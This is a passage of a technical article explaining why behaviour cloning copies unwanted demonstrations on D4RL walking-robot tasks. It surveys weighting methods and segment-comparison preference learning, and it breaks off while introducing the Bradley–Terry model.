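# Imitating unpreferred demonstrations versus learning a policy from preferences

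## Policies, demonstrations and simulated walking robots

Behaviour cloning trains a robot to copy the behaviour recorded in each situation. Preference-based learning instead uses the judgements of people who compare short pieces of recorded behaviour and say which they like better. The difference matters most when the recordings include behaviour that the robot's users do not want. Cloning reproduces the unwanted behaviour along with the rest, whereas people's comparisons give a learner, at least in principle, the information it needs to avoid it. Researchers often study this on simulated robots that walk, hop or run, because a simulator lets them test a trained robot accurately and as often as they like.

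One of these robots is walker2d, a flat two-legged figure that moves only forwards, backwards, up and down. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulated task, lists the robot's parts in its documentation page *Walker2D* as a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. The training data for this robot can contain both steady walking and stumbling. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) show such a case in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, where a walker trained to imitate the data copied a piece of behaviour that people had ranked as worse, and a walker trained on preferences did not.

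The state is the description of the robot at one moment. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines it for a robot on flat ground as the positions and velocities of all its links. The walker's state has 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles, and nine velocities. It does not include the distance already covered. An action is a set of six torques, one for each hinge, each between −1 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. In this work the rule is usually a neural network.

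A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from running a policy in the simulator until the attempt ends. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, often 100 steps in the locomotion tests. The walker's steps are 0.008 seconds apart, so 100 steps cover less than a second of walking.

At every step the simulator also computes a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The reward is 1 if the walker is upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty for large torques (a thousandth of the sum of their squares, so at most 0.006). The return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory.

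A demonstration is recorded behaviour, of any quality, given to a learner as training data. Some robot datasets record skilled people, but the walker's demonstrations come from other policies, many of them only partly trained. Offline learning means learning from a fixed set of such recordings with no new attempts in the environment, so the learner cannot try out a gait to see whether the walker falls. Researchers use the simulator again only after training, when they run the finished policy and add up its rewards.

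### What makes a demonstration unpreferred

An unpreferred demonstration is recorded behaviour that a person ranks below an alternative or marks as unwanted. Other terms used in papers are "non-preferred" and "undesirable". Unlike three other labels that often apply to the same recordings, this one depends only on a person's judgement.

A suboptimal demonstration has a lower return than the task allows. Anyone with the reward function can identify one without consulting other people. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the dataset collection behind most experiments in this field, uses "suboptimal data" in roughly this sense, for recordings that may not come from optimal agents.

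In a noisy demonstration, an error in execution makes the body do something other than what the demonstrator intended. Such errors are hard to identify from a recording alone. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The recording shows that the grasp failed, but not whether the estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable or the movement came too late. A partly trained walker can stumble without any error in execution, because the policy may have produced bad torques that the simulator applied exactly.

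An unsafe demonstration violates a constraint, which is a limit separate from the reward, so its return may well be high. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) define such problems with two functions, f and g. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total of f among those whose expected total of g is at most zero. If f were the walker's speed and g counted overloaded joints, a fast run that overloaded a knee would score well on f but violate the limit on g.

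Demonstrations can be close to optimal and still unpreferred, as two of Kallinteris's datasets of the walker show. The *Expert* dataset comes from a policy trained for 25 million steps, which "runs with a wide gait very fast, while falling rarely". The *Simple* dataset comes from a policy trained for 1.5 million steps, which stays upright and walks at a decent speed in a natural-looking way. The reward grows with speed, so the *Expert* policy should get the higher return. But someone who wants a robot to walk through a building might prefer the slower, more natural walk, even though it is suboptimal.

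That user is hypothetical, but the same gap exists in the instructions for an actual study. To produce preference labels for half-cheetah, a running robot, An and colleagues first favoured whichever robot moved further forward. Where two did about equally well, they favoured the one whose posture was more stable, or that "staggers less". The half-cheetah's reward has no term for staggering, so of two segments with the same return, the one that staggers more could be unpreferred without being any less optimal.

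"Unpreferred" can also be relative or absolute. In the relative sense, a person has judged another segment better, so the label depends on the comparison. A slow shuffle is preferred to a fall but not to a steady walk. The label also doesn't show whether the walking is good, since both segments in a pair may be good or both may be bad. In the absolute sense, a person marks a recording as bad without comparing it with anything. A training method that treats the two senses alike may move a policy away from good walking that was only judged worse than something else.

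### The three locomotion tasks

D4RL pairs each dataset with a simulator for testing. Its locomotion tasks include the walker, hopper and half-cheetah, all of which are two-dimensional. The three remain in use, and *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) tests its method on them.

Hopper has a single leg. According to Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, it has a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot connected by three hinges, and its state consists of 11 numbers. Like the walker's reward, Hopper's combines a fixed amount for each step without a fall, a reward for forward speed, and a penalty for large torques. Li and colleagues describe the goal as moving forward as fast as possible without falling down.

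In both tasks, an episode is one attempt from start to finish, and it ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, whichever comes first. The simulator detects a fall from the position of the torso. For the walker, the torso must stay between 0.8 and 2 metres high and tilt no more than one radian (about 57 degrees) in either direction.

Half-cheetah is a running figure with a front leg and a back leg, and a policy controls six of its joints. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* describes a reward with two parts, forward speed minus a penalty for large torques, which is weighted 100 times as heavily as the walker's. The reward has no bonus for staying upright. Falling does not end the episode, so a half-cheetah that tips onto its back stays there, receiving little reward, until step 1,000. Every half-cheetah recording therefore has the same length, whereas a short recording in hopper or walker2d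 is a sign of failure. Half-cheetah's steps are also longer, at 0.05 seconds each, so a person shown 100 steps sees five seconds of running.

### How the datasets were made

Each robot has five kinds of dataset, which differ in the policy that produced the behaviour. The main tool was soft actor-critic, an algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error in the simulator.

- The random dataset comes from a network with random initial settings and no training.
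- For the medium dataset, Fu and colleagues stopped the training early and recorded a million steps from the partly trained policy.
- The medium-replay dataset is the history of the training itself. The algorithm stores the steps it has taken in a replay buffer, and the dataset holds everything in that buffer up to the point where the policy reached the medium level.
- The expert dataset comes from a policy trained to completion, as *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it.
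- The medium-expert dataset combines medium and expert data in equal amounts.

Papers differ on how good "medium" is. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* puts it at about a third of the expert's performance, and *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) at about half. The second paper also lists the size and returns of nine datasets, which put medium's mean return at 40% of the expert's for hopper, 45% for half-cheetah and 58% for the walker. The table below gives the paper's figures, with the average episode length calculated from them.

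| Robot | Dataset | Episodes | Average steps per episode | Mean return | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium-replay | 2,041 | 197 | 467 | 3,193 |
| Hopper | medium | 2,186 | 457 | 1,422 | 3,222 |
| Hopper | expert | 1,027 | 973 | 3,511 | 3,759 |
| Walker2d | medium-replay | 1,093 | 276 | 683 | 4,132 |
| Walker2d | medium | 1,190 | 840 | 2,852 | 4,227 |
| Walker2d | expert | 1,000 | 999 | 4,921 | 5,012 |
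| Half-cheetah | medium-replay | 202 | 1,000 | 3,093 | 4,985 |
| Half-cheetah | medium | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,770 | 5,309 |
| Half-cheetah | expert | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,656 | 11,252 |

The walker's medium-replay data are the mixture of steady walking and stumbling from the opening example. The dataset has 302,000 steps, so at most 302 of its 1,093 episodes can have lasted the full 1,000 steps. The rest, more than two thirds, ended early, which in this task means the walker fell. The mean return is 683, lower than the return of almost 1,000 for standing still for a full episode. The best episode reached 4,132, not far below the expert average. A learner that copies everything copies far more failed attempts than good ones, though the failed attempts are shorter and so make up a smaller share of the data than of the episodes.

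Medium-expert is also a mixture, but it combines two levels of skill in equal parts, and the weaker half is competent much of the time. An and colleagues chose medium-replay and medium-expert for their locomotion tests because the trajectories in these two vary most in quality. Fu and colleagues proposed mixing datasets because they expected methods that keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour might fail when the recordings include poor trajectories. The other three kinds each come from one policy, but their episodes can still vary. Hopper's medium policy often fell, with an average episode of 457 steps, and its best episode earned more than twice its mean return.

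The datasets also exist in more than one version. Fu and colleagues list 100,930 steps for the walker's medium-replay data, a third of the number in the later table. According to the notes in the *D4RL* code repository, a new release, v2, corrected hopper's performance and some of the position and velocity data. Two papers that name the same dataset may therefore have used different data, so small differences between their results deserve some caution.

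### The normalised score

Returns differ greatly in scale from one robot to another. A return of 3,500 is expert hopping and mediocre running for a half-cheetah. Fu and colleagues therefore rescale them:

normalised score = 100 × (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

R is the average return of the policy under test. R_random is the average return over 100 episodes of actions drawn uniformly at random, and R_expert is the average return of a reference policy trained with soft actor-critic. A score of 0 means the policy does as well as random actions, and 100 means it does as well as the reference policy.

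For half-cheetah, *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the two reference returns as −280.18 and 12,135.0. A policy that matched the medium dataset's average return of 4,770.33 would score 100 × (4,770.33 + 280.18) / (12,135.0 + 280.18), or 40.7. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference expert is not the best possible policy. In hopper, the expert dataset's average return scores about 108 by the same calculation.

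In this formula, R is the return under the task's own reward, even for a policy that learned only from people's comparisons. The formula does not include the person's judgement, so a walker with a fast, wide gait would score well even if the people who labelled its training data disliked the way it ran.

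## Why behaviour cloning reproduces unpreferred behaviour

Behaviour cloning turns the recordings into an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the state as the input and the recorded action as the right answer. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, write the loss that training minimises as

L(π) = −E[log π(a | s)]

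where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and E is the average over all recorded pairs of state and action. Every pair counts equally, whether it comes from a steady walk or from the last steps before a fall.

To find the policy with the lowest loss, take a single state s and let p(a | s) be the share of recorded visits to s in which action a follows. (Two recordings of a walker never pass through exactly the same 17 numbers, so "a state" here means a small region of similar states.) The loss at that state is

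−Σ p(a | s) log π(a | s) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

H(p) is the entropy, which measures how varied the recorded actions are and does not depend on the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when π equals p. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) reduce the objective to a divergence in the same way in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*.

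When several demonstrators made the recordings, p is a mixture of their policies. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, write the clone as

π_clone(a | s) = Σ_i p(i | s) π_i(a | s)

where π_i is the policy of demonstrator i and p(i | s) is the probability that i is the one acting at s. This is the best case for cloning, with unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit them. More data and a larger network bring the clone closer to the mixture, which contains the unpreferred behaviour at its recorded frequency.

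In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) trace the fault to the standard practice of using the actual dataset in place of an ideal one. The usual derivation of the loss assumes a dataset of the actions the person meant to show, but the robot has only the actions they did show, including mistakes. The loss does not distinguish the actions people wanted from the others.

### Mixing and averaging

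Suppose 40% of the recorded actions at some state are unpreferred. A stochastic clone samples its actions from its learned probabilities, so it takes an unpreferred action there 40% of the time. Over ten independent choices like this, the probability that it avoids every unpreferred action is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. For the walker, ten consecutive steps last 0.08 seconds.

A clone can produce a much smaller share of clean attempts than the recordings it was trained on. Suppose each attempt involves ten choices, and 60% of the recorded attempts avoid the unpreferred action at all ten while the other 40% take it every time. If both kinds of recording keep passing through the same states, the clone learns to take the unpreferred action with 40% probability at each choice. It makes each choice separately instead of following one demonstrator through an attempt, so only about six of its attempts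 in a thousand are clean. The recordings and the clone both average four unpreferred actions per attempt, but the clone spreads them over nearly all of its attempts.

A perfect clone that starts from the same states as the recorded attempts has an expected return equal to their average return, leaving aside attempts that the time limit cuts short. The number of visits to a state equals the number of attempts that start there plus the number of arrivals from other states. Because the clone takes each action in each state in the recorded proportions, it visits each state as often per attempt, on average, as the recorded attempts did.

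Tanaka and colleagues trained clones on nine D4RL datasets and reported normalised scores. The average returns from the previous section can be put on the same scale, which allows a rough check. For medium-expert, the average below pools the episodes of the medium and expert datasets.

| Dataset | Average of the recordings | Score of the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 14.4 |
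| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 54.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Walker2d medium | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| Half-cheetah medium-replay | 27.2 | 37.1 |
| Half-cheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.7 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 60.9 |

The cloned policies score within about 13 points of the average episode on every dataset, and within one point on the two datasets where most episodes are poor. The best episode in walker2d medium-replay would score about 90, but cloning makes almost no use of it.

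Zhan and colleagues report a much larger loss from mixing. On a 10 × 10 grid where each step gives a reward of −1, they trained two policies to reach a goal reasonably fast while making any clone of the pair as slow as possible. The pair averaged −15.27, the clone −45.18 and an optimal policy −9. By the balance argument, a clone weighted by actual visits should have scored close to the pair, so the mixing weights were probably different. During training, Zhan and colleagues randomly chose one of the two policies again at every state. If one policy always goes left around an obstacle and the other always goes right, a clone weighted by visits takes one side and stays on it, because each side has recordings from only one policy. A clone that weights both policies equally everywhere keeps turning back. The result shows how badly two policies can combine, but it is a poor guide to how a clone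 of ordinary recordings will score.

Many clones cannot represent a mixture at all, because their policy outputs one action per state, or a bell curve centred on one action. Training then amounts to minimising the squared distance between the output and the recorded actions. Let the recorded torques at a state be +1 in 60% of cases and −1 in the other 40%. For an output x the average squared error is

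0.6(x − 1)² + 0.4(x + 1)²

which is smallest at x = 0.2. The error there is 0.96, against 1.6 for an output of +1, so the training procedure moves a clone that already outputs the majority's action away from it. The result is a weak push in the majority's direction that nobody demonstrated. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, accordingly want cloning data to come from one skilled expert whose actions at each state have a single peak. A more flexible policy that can represent two peaks avoids the averaging, but it goes back to choosing −1 in 40% of cases.

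Averaging helps with one kind of imperfect demonstration. Sagheb and Losey model a recorded action as the intended action plus an error. If the errors at a state average to zero, as those from a hand tremor might, the mean of many recordings is the intended action. More recordings do not cancel out a disliked gait that makes up 40% of the data, because it is not this kind of error.

### Compounding error

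Behaviour cloning has another weakness, even when every demonstration is excellent. A small mistake puts the robot in a state slightly unlike the recorded ones, where its next action is less reliable, so it drifts further. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) describes how this drift carries robots into regions where the policy's output is unstable and often leads to failure. Tanaka and colleagues list this compounding error separately from the equal weighting of all samples.

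A perfect clone makes no copying mistakes, so it has no compounding error, but it still reproduces any unpreferred behaviour in the demonstrations. The two problems also need different remedies. Pfeifer and colleagues' policy looks up the most similar recorded states as the robot runs and bases its action on what the expert did there. With expert data only, this improved on standard cloning by 15–46%. On mixed data, more accurate copying would presumably reproduce the mixture more accurately.

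In practice the two problems add up. Wang and colleagues trained a clone to control a simulated humanoid using one expert's recordings, which averaged 0.92 on a scale where 1 is the best, and the clone scored 0.87. When they added recordings from a poor policy, the average score of the data fell to 0.58 and the clone's score fell to 0.29. Reproducing the mixture would explain a fall to 0.58, so the rest must come from averaging, copying errors or both. For Ant, a four-legged robot that is easier to keep upright, a clone trained on the same kind of mixture scored 0.53, the same as the average of its data.

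### Unpreferred behaviour in states of its own

So far, the good and bad actions have been recorded in the same states, but they often occur in different ones. A walker that is pitching forward is in a state that steady walking never reaches, and the recordings from that state may show little except flailing and a fall. Cloning might seem safe in this case, since every recorded action along the steady walk is good.

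Even if bad behaviour occurs only in states that good behaviour never visits, cloning it is safe only if the clone never reaches those states. The simulator starts every walker attempt from nearly the same standing pose, so a recording that ends in a fall shares its early states with the good recordings before diverging from them. At that point, a perfect clone takes the actions that lead to the bad states as often as the recordings do, and afterwards it has only bad behaviour to copy. The unpreferred behaviour therefore returns at its recorded rate. The exception is a dataset whose bad recordings begin in states the robot will never encounter in use.

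Compounding error can also lead a clone to reproduce unpreferred behaviour. A clone that drifts off the steady walk may reach states where the only recorded actions come from policies about to fall. The clone might not do better without these recordings, since its output in those states would then be a guess. Poor recordings can also contain recoveries. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) describes a coffee-making demonstration in which the robot fumbled the coffee pod, nudged it upright and then inserted it correctly.

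Bad recordings can even change what the clone does in the good states, because a single set of parameters has to fit both. Parekh and colleagues prove this for a very simple policy, a bell curve whose centre is θ times the state, where θ is one learned number. Each demonstrated behaviour i has its own θ_i and its own separate region of states. If the states in each region have the same average square, cloning gives

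θ = Σ_i ρ_i θ_i

where ρ_i is behaviour i's share of the data. With θ = 1 for good behaviour in 60% of the data and θ = −1 for bad behaviour in the rest, the clone uses 0.2 everywhere, so its actions in the good region are a fifth of the right size.

A neural network can learn different responses in different regions, so this interference need not happen. Parekh and colleagues give only a worst-case bound for networks. If training stops with a divergence of L remaining, the divergence on behaviour i is at most L/ρ_i, where ρ_i is that behaviour's share of the data. With L = 0.02, the bound is 0.05 for a behaviour that makes up 40% of the data and 1.0 for one that makes up 2%. The bound shrinks to zero as the fit improves. It matters most when good behaviour is a small part of a large, badly fitted dataset.

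Parekh and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency on a simulated robot arm that picked up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. They trained clones on 63 demonstrations, divided either equally or with 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others. Success at the under-represented position was significantly lower in all three cases. Having only 9 examples could explain this by itself, but when they repeated those 9 until each position had an equal share, the clone did about as well as one trained on 21 different demonstrations for that position, except with the block on the right, which was the hardest to reach. The lower success was therefore mostly due to the position's small share of the data. All the demonstrations were good, so the experiment supports the frequency explanation but does not test unpreferred behaviour directly.

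### Filtering and weighting with outside information

The simplest repair is to stop counting every pair equally. Weighted cloning maximises

E[w(s, a) log π(a | s)], with w(s, a) ≥ 0

and by the same derivation as before its best policy is

π(a | s) = w(s, a) p(a | s) / Σ_b w(s, b) p(b | s)

In the example with 60% good actions, a weight of 0.1 on the unpreferred ones reduces their probability from 40% to 0.04/0.64, or about 6%. The squared-error clone's output rises from 0.2 to 0.875. A weight of zero removes the unpreferred actions, so the clone outputs +1. Choosing the weights is difficult because it requires some way to tell which recordings are good.

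If every step has a recorded reward, the trajectories can be ranked by return and only the top 10% cloned. According to Wang and colleagues, this works only if the expert performs much better than the others, the share of expert data is known, and the rewards contain little noise. Ranking by return also identifies suboptimal behaviour rather than unpreferred behaviour. Applied to a mixture of the fast, wide gait and the slower natural walk from the previous section, it would keep the fast gait regardless of which one users preferred. As Tanaka and colleagues point out, it also discards the good parts of poor attempts, because it accepts or rejects whole trajectories.

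Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC), which Haoran Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses examples instead of rewards. It needs a small set of expert recordings and a larger set of unknown quality. The discriminator is a classifier D that gives each pair a number between 0 and 1, higher for pairs that resemble the expert's. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) gives its loss as

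η E_expert[−log D] + E_unlabelled[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)]

The first term rewards high scores for expert pairs, and the second rewards low scores for unlabelled pairs. But the second term also penalises high scores for unlabelled pairs that are as good as the expert's. If such pairs make up a fraction η of the unlabelled data, the third term cancels their contribution on average. This technique, called positive-unlabelled learning, trains a classifier from positive and unlabelled examples, without confirmed negatives. D also takes log π(a | s) as an input, so the policy and the discriminator train together.

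Sagheb and Losey summarise DWBC as weighted cloning, with weights near 1 for expert behaviour and near 0 for novice behaviour. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) notes that the actual policy objective is more complicated, with two extra constants to set. It also describes a simpler weight, which is a state-action pair's frequency under the expert divided by its frequency in the pooled data. Multiplying the pooled frequencies by this ratio gives the expert's frequencies, so the best policy under this weighting is the expert's. DWBC's discriminator takes an extra input, so it is not guaranteed to estimate such frequencies.

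Wang and colleagues' method, positive-unlabelled behavioural cloning (PUBC), either keeps or discards each trajectory. It starts from a seed of the desired expert's data, typically 0.1% to 0.4% of the size of the full dataset, and creates negative examples by pairing states with actions that do not belong to them. Several classifiers then score every state-action pair, average their scores over each trajectory and vote on whether to keep it. The selected trajectories become the positive examples for the next round, until the selection changes by less than 2%. Ordinary behavioural cloning then trains a policy on the final selection.

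The humanoid test used four mixtures. One combined two experts with similar returns but different behaviour, and the researchers wanted only one of them. The other three added a weak policy, noise, or all of these to the expert they wanted. Each score below is an average over three training runs.

| Humanoid data | Average of the data | Plain clone | Top 10% | Top 50% | DWBC | PUBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
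| Two experts | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Expert and weak policy | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Expert and noise | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| All combined | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Ranking by return works best when the demonstrations differ only in quality and half of them are good. It works badly on the mixture of two experts, because return barely separates the wanted habits from the unwanted ones. This mixture is the closest to a case where the unpreferred behaviour is not suboptimal. PUBC classified 99.7% of the mixture's trajectories correctly, so a small seed of examples was enough to distinguish one style of movement from another. The score of 0.85 measures return, so a clone of the unwanted expert would score about the same.

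*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) points out that DWBC needs the expert's actions as well as the states. Some other methods that learn from expert examples do not need the actions. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) finds that the discriminator tends to become biased when the expert set is very small relative to the other data. Resemblance to the expert is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that competent behaviour is wasted when it occurs in states the expert never visited, because it gets a low weight. Its method instead weights each action by its estimated advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the current policy would do.

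### Judging quality from the recordings alone

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to do without rewards or expert examples by assuming what good behaviour looks like.

Sojib and colleagues assume that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. Their method, GiB, finds the demonstrations that are consistent with the majority, divides every demonstration into subtasks, and gives a weight of 0 to the subtasks that deviate most from those consistent demonstrations. The other subtasks keep a weight of 1, so the policy can still learn from the good parts of a flawed demonstration. On four simulated manipulation tasks, the average success rate was 0.65 with all the data, 0.71 after removing every demonstration known to be bad, and 0.73 with GiB.

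The gain was much larger, from 0.15 to 0.70, for a real robot arm that had to put an object in a drawer and close it. That result needs some caution because the bad demonstrations were the researchers' own imitations of common mistakes, and the 0.15 figure comes from 20 trials. Training on the 40 good demonstrations alone also gave 0.15, so the bad data cannot have been the main obstacle. The majority assumption would fail on the walker's medium-replay data, where most episodes end in a fall.

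BCND, an older method, relies on the majority in a simpler way. According to Sagheb and Losey, it weights each recorded action by the probability that the previous round's policy gave it. If two actions start at 60% and 40%, the next rounds give 69% and 31%, then 77% and 23%, and the less common action gradually disappears. If the unpreferred action is the more common one, the same process removes the good action.

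Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, assumes that the action a person intended is close to the one they took. It defines a ball of nearby actions around each recorded action and trains the policy to choose confidently within that ball. Since a network tends to give similar outputs in similar states, this favours a simple rule that passes through most of the balls. To test the method, the researchers had twenty people each play air hockey for two minutes by steering a real robot arm, then trained 50 policies per method on samples of the pooled data. The Counter-BC policies hit the puck significantly more often than policies trained with plain cloning, BCND or cloning with learned weights.

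This is good evidence that the method corrects slips, but it does not extend to disagreement about what the robot should do, because the method requires all the demonstrators to have the same intention. With the recommended radius of 0.2 to 0.5 on actions scaled to a maximum size of 1, the ball around −1 stays far from +1. Sagheb and Losey expect that if demonstrators had different goals, the policy would collapse onto one of those goals, and the method does not ensure that it would be the preferred one.

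Parekh and colleagues need the data grouped by behaviour, but they don't need to know which group is good. They first consider Remix, an existing method that gives more weight to whichever group the policy fits worst compared with a reference policy. With 100 optimal and 50 suboptimal demonstrations of the picking task, Remix made the clone worse at all three block positions because it shifted weight towards the suboptimal data. Their replacement estimates the lowest loss achievable on each group and aims to bring the policy's loss equally close to that minimum on every group. In a test where 67% of the data was optimal, it gave the optimal data a weight of 0.94 and the suboptimal data 0.06. Success at picking was higher than with Remix, significantly so at two of the three positions, though on a second task the choice of method made no significant difference. The suboptimal group was also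 harder to fit, so an unpreferred gait that is regular and easy to copy might well keep its weight.

Tanaka and colleagues' method, SynIL, uses coordination as the sign of skill. It measures how well a few patterns of joint movement can summarise each 200-step stretch of a recording, and adds a small bonus for variation so that standing still does not score highly. A learned reward spreads these scores over individual steps. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), then uses the reward to weight the recorded actions. Tanaka and colleagues produced their plain clones by setting one constant in IQL to zero, which makes all the weights equal.

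SynIL raised the walker's medium-replay score from 15.5 to 74.5 and hopper's from 14.4 to 99.9. Half-cheetah's score rose only from 37.1 to 40.6, and on hopper's medium data SynIL scored 46.6, below cloning's 54.4. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the bonus for variation to match the true rewards, so the method did use some reward information. They also warn that a repeated failure can be highly coordinated. A fast, wide gait that people dislike can also be highly coordinated.

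*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that recordings alone cannot reveal which behaviour is optimal. It assumes that all the demonstrators mix the same two behaviours, one optimal and one suboptimal, in different proportions. If the recordings are labelled by demonstrator, the method can separate the two behaviours statistically. But swapping the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" would explain the data equally well, so an expert has to judge at least one example. The method is also not purely offline, because the policy is then trained in the environment.

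### Why a weight cannot push

All the weights in this family are zero or positive, as they are in several offline reinforcement learning methods that extend cloning. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), Kang, Ma and colleagues write the objective of critic-regularised regression as the log-probability of recorded actions times a non-negative function that rises with an action's estimated value. A common choice for this function is the exponential of the advantage, a form that advantage-weighted regression and IQL also use. Tanaka and colleagues set IQL's constant, which multiplies the advantage, to 3, so an action with an advantage of −1 gets a weight of e^−3, or about 0.05.

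When the data contain both a good and a bad action for the same state, giving the bad action a small weight is enough to make the policy less likely to choose it. The probabilities must add up to one, so raising the good action's probability lowers the bad one's. This works only if the data include an alternative to the bad action in that state.

At a state where every recorded action is unpreferred, such as when the walker is already pitching forward, there is no preferred alternative. Suppose only one action is recorded there, with a weight of 0.01. The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for the best policy, so it cancels and the action keeps a probability of 1. If the weight is exactly zero, the state drops out of the objective, and the network's output there depends on what it learned from other states. That output may still be the unpreferred action,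 and training would not correct it.

Averaging recorded actions cannot produce a better action that lies outside their range. Suppose the torques recorded in one state are −1 and −0.5, that both lead to a fall, and that +0.5 would have kept the walker upright. A clone trained with squared error outputs a weighted average of the recorded torques. If the weights are non-negative, that average lies between −1 and −0.5, so the clone cannot output +0.5.

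With a negative weight, training lowers the probability of the unpreferred action even where the recordings contain nothing better. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adapts DWBC to allow this by subtracting the score of a second discriminator, trained on recordings marked as bad, so that the combined score can fall below zero. The negative term needs a limit because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero, so training could keep improving the objective forever by making one action less likely. A negative weight also doesn't specify which action should replace the unpreferred one. Pushing the policy away from −1 does not lead it to +0.5 without some evidence that people would like that action better.

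## What a comparison between two segments tells the learner

Comparisons can supply some of that evidence. A person watches two segments of equal length and says which is better. The answer becomes a preference triple (σ0, σ1, y), where σ0 and σ1 are the segments and y is the preference label. In An and colleagues' convention, y is 0 if the person prefers σ0, 1 if they prefer σ1, and 0.5 if they like both equally. Some studies also let people say they cannot compare the two, and leave those pairs out of the data.

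The triple contains no reward and no correct action. Comparisons are appealing because people can often judge behaviour they could not produce. For example, almost anyone can see which of two walkers is stumbling, though nobody could choose six torques for the walker 125 times a second.

### Why people compare segments

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes an early method in which a robot performs a candidate policy and an expert ranks the whole performance against earlier ones. The method fits a scoring function to the rankings, and the robot uses the scores to search for its next candidate. In a simulated maze, where each performance lasted 2,000 steps, the robot needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the goal, while a search that used the rankings without a learned score needed 140. A program produced the rankings by checking which run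 came closer to the goal or got there sooner, so the test does not show how well a person would rank such long runs. Akrour and colleagues suspected that what an expert likes or dislikes may be only a fragment of the trajectory.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had an expert, again a program, compare fragments directly. For each query, the expert chose which of two runs from the same starting state was closer to the target behaviour. The runs lasted 10 steps, or 300 for a simulated bicycle whose steps were very short.

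In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked real people such questions. Most were contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. The paper also dropped the requirement that both segments start from the same state, because a learner cannot always return a robot to a chosen state. Offline learning has to drop it too, because the segments must come from existing recordings.

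A single action is too little to judge because it is over in an instant and a viewer can't see the torques. Christiano and colleagues found that if they used single frames instead of clips on simulated robots, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, while for longer clips the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this longer range, which lasted one or two seconds. People took three to five seconds to answer an average query.

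Whole trajectories have the opposite problem. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of comparing two car journeys that each last for hours. It also notes that several short comparisons provide more information than one long comparison of the same total length. Ten pairs of 100-step segments give ten answers, compared with one from a single pair of 1,000-step trajectories. It is also harder to tell which part of a whole trajectory led to its label, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges, although its own method uses whole trajectories.

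Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons between segments much more easily than consistent scores, such as marks out of ten. Even without human inconsistency, a learner on the simulated robots did much better when trained to predict which segment had the higher total reward than when trained to predict the exact totals, probably because the totals varied so much in scale.

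### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from a label, a method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every state and action a score r̂(s, a) and adds up the scores over each segment to get totals R0 and R1. The probability that a person prefers σ0 is then

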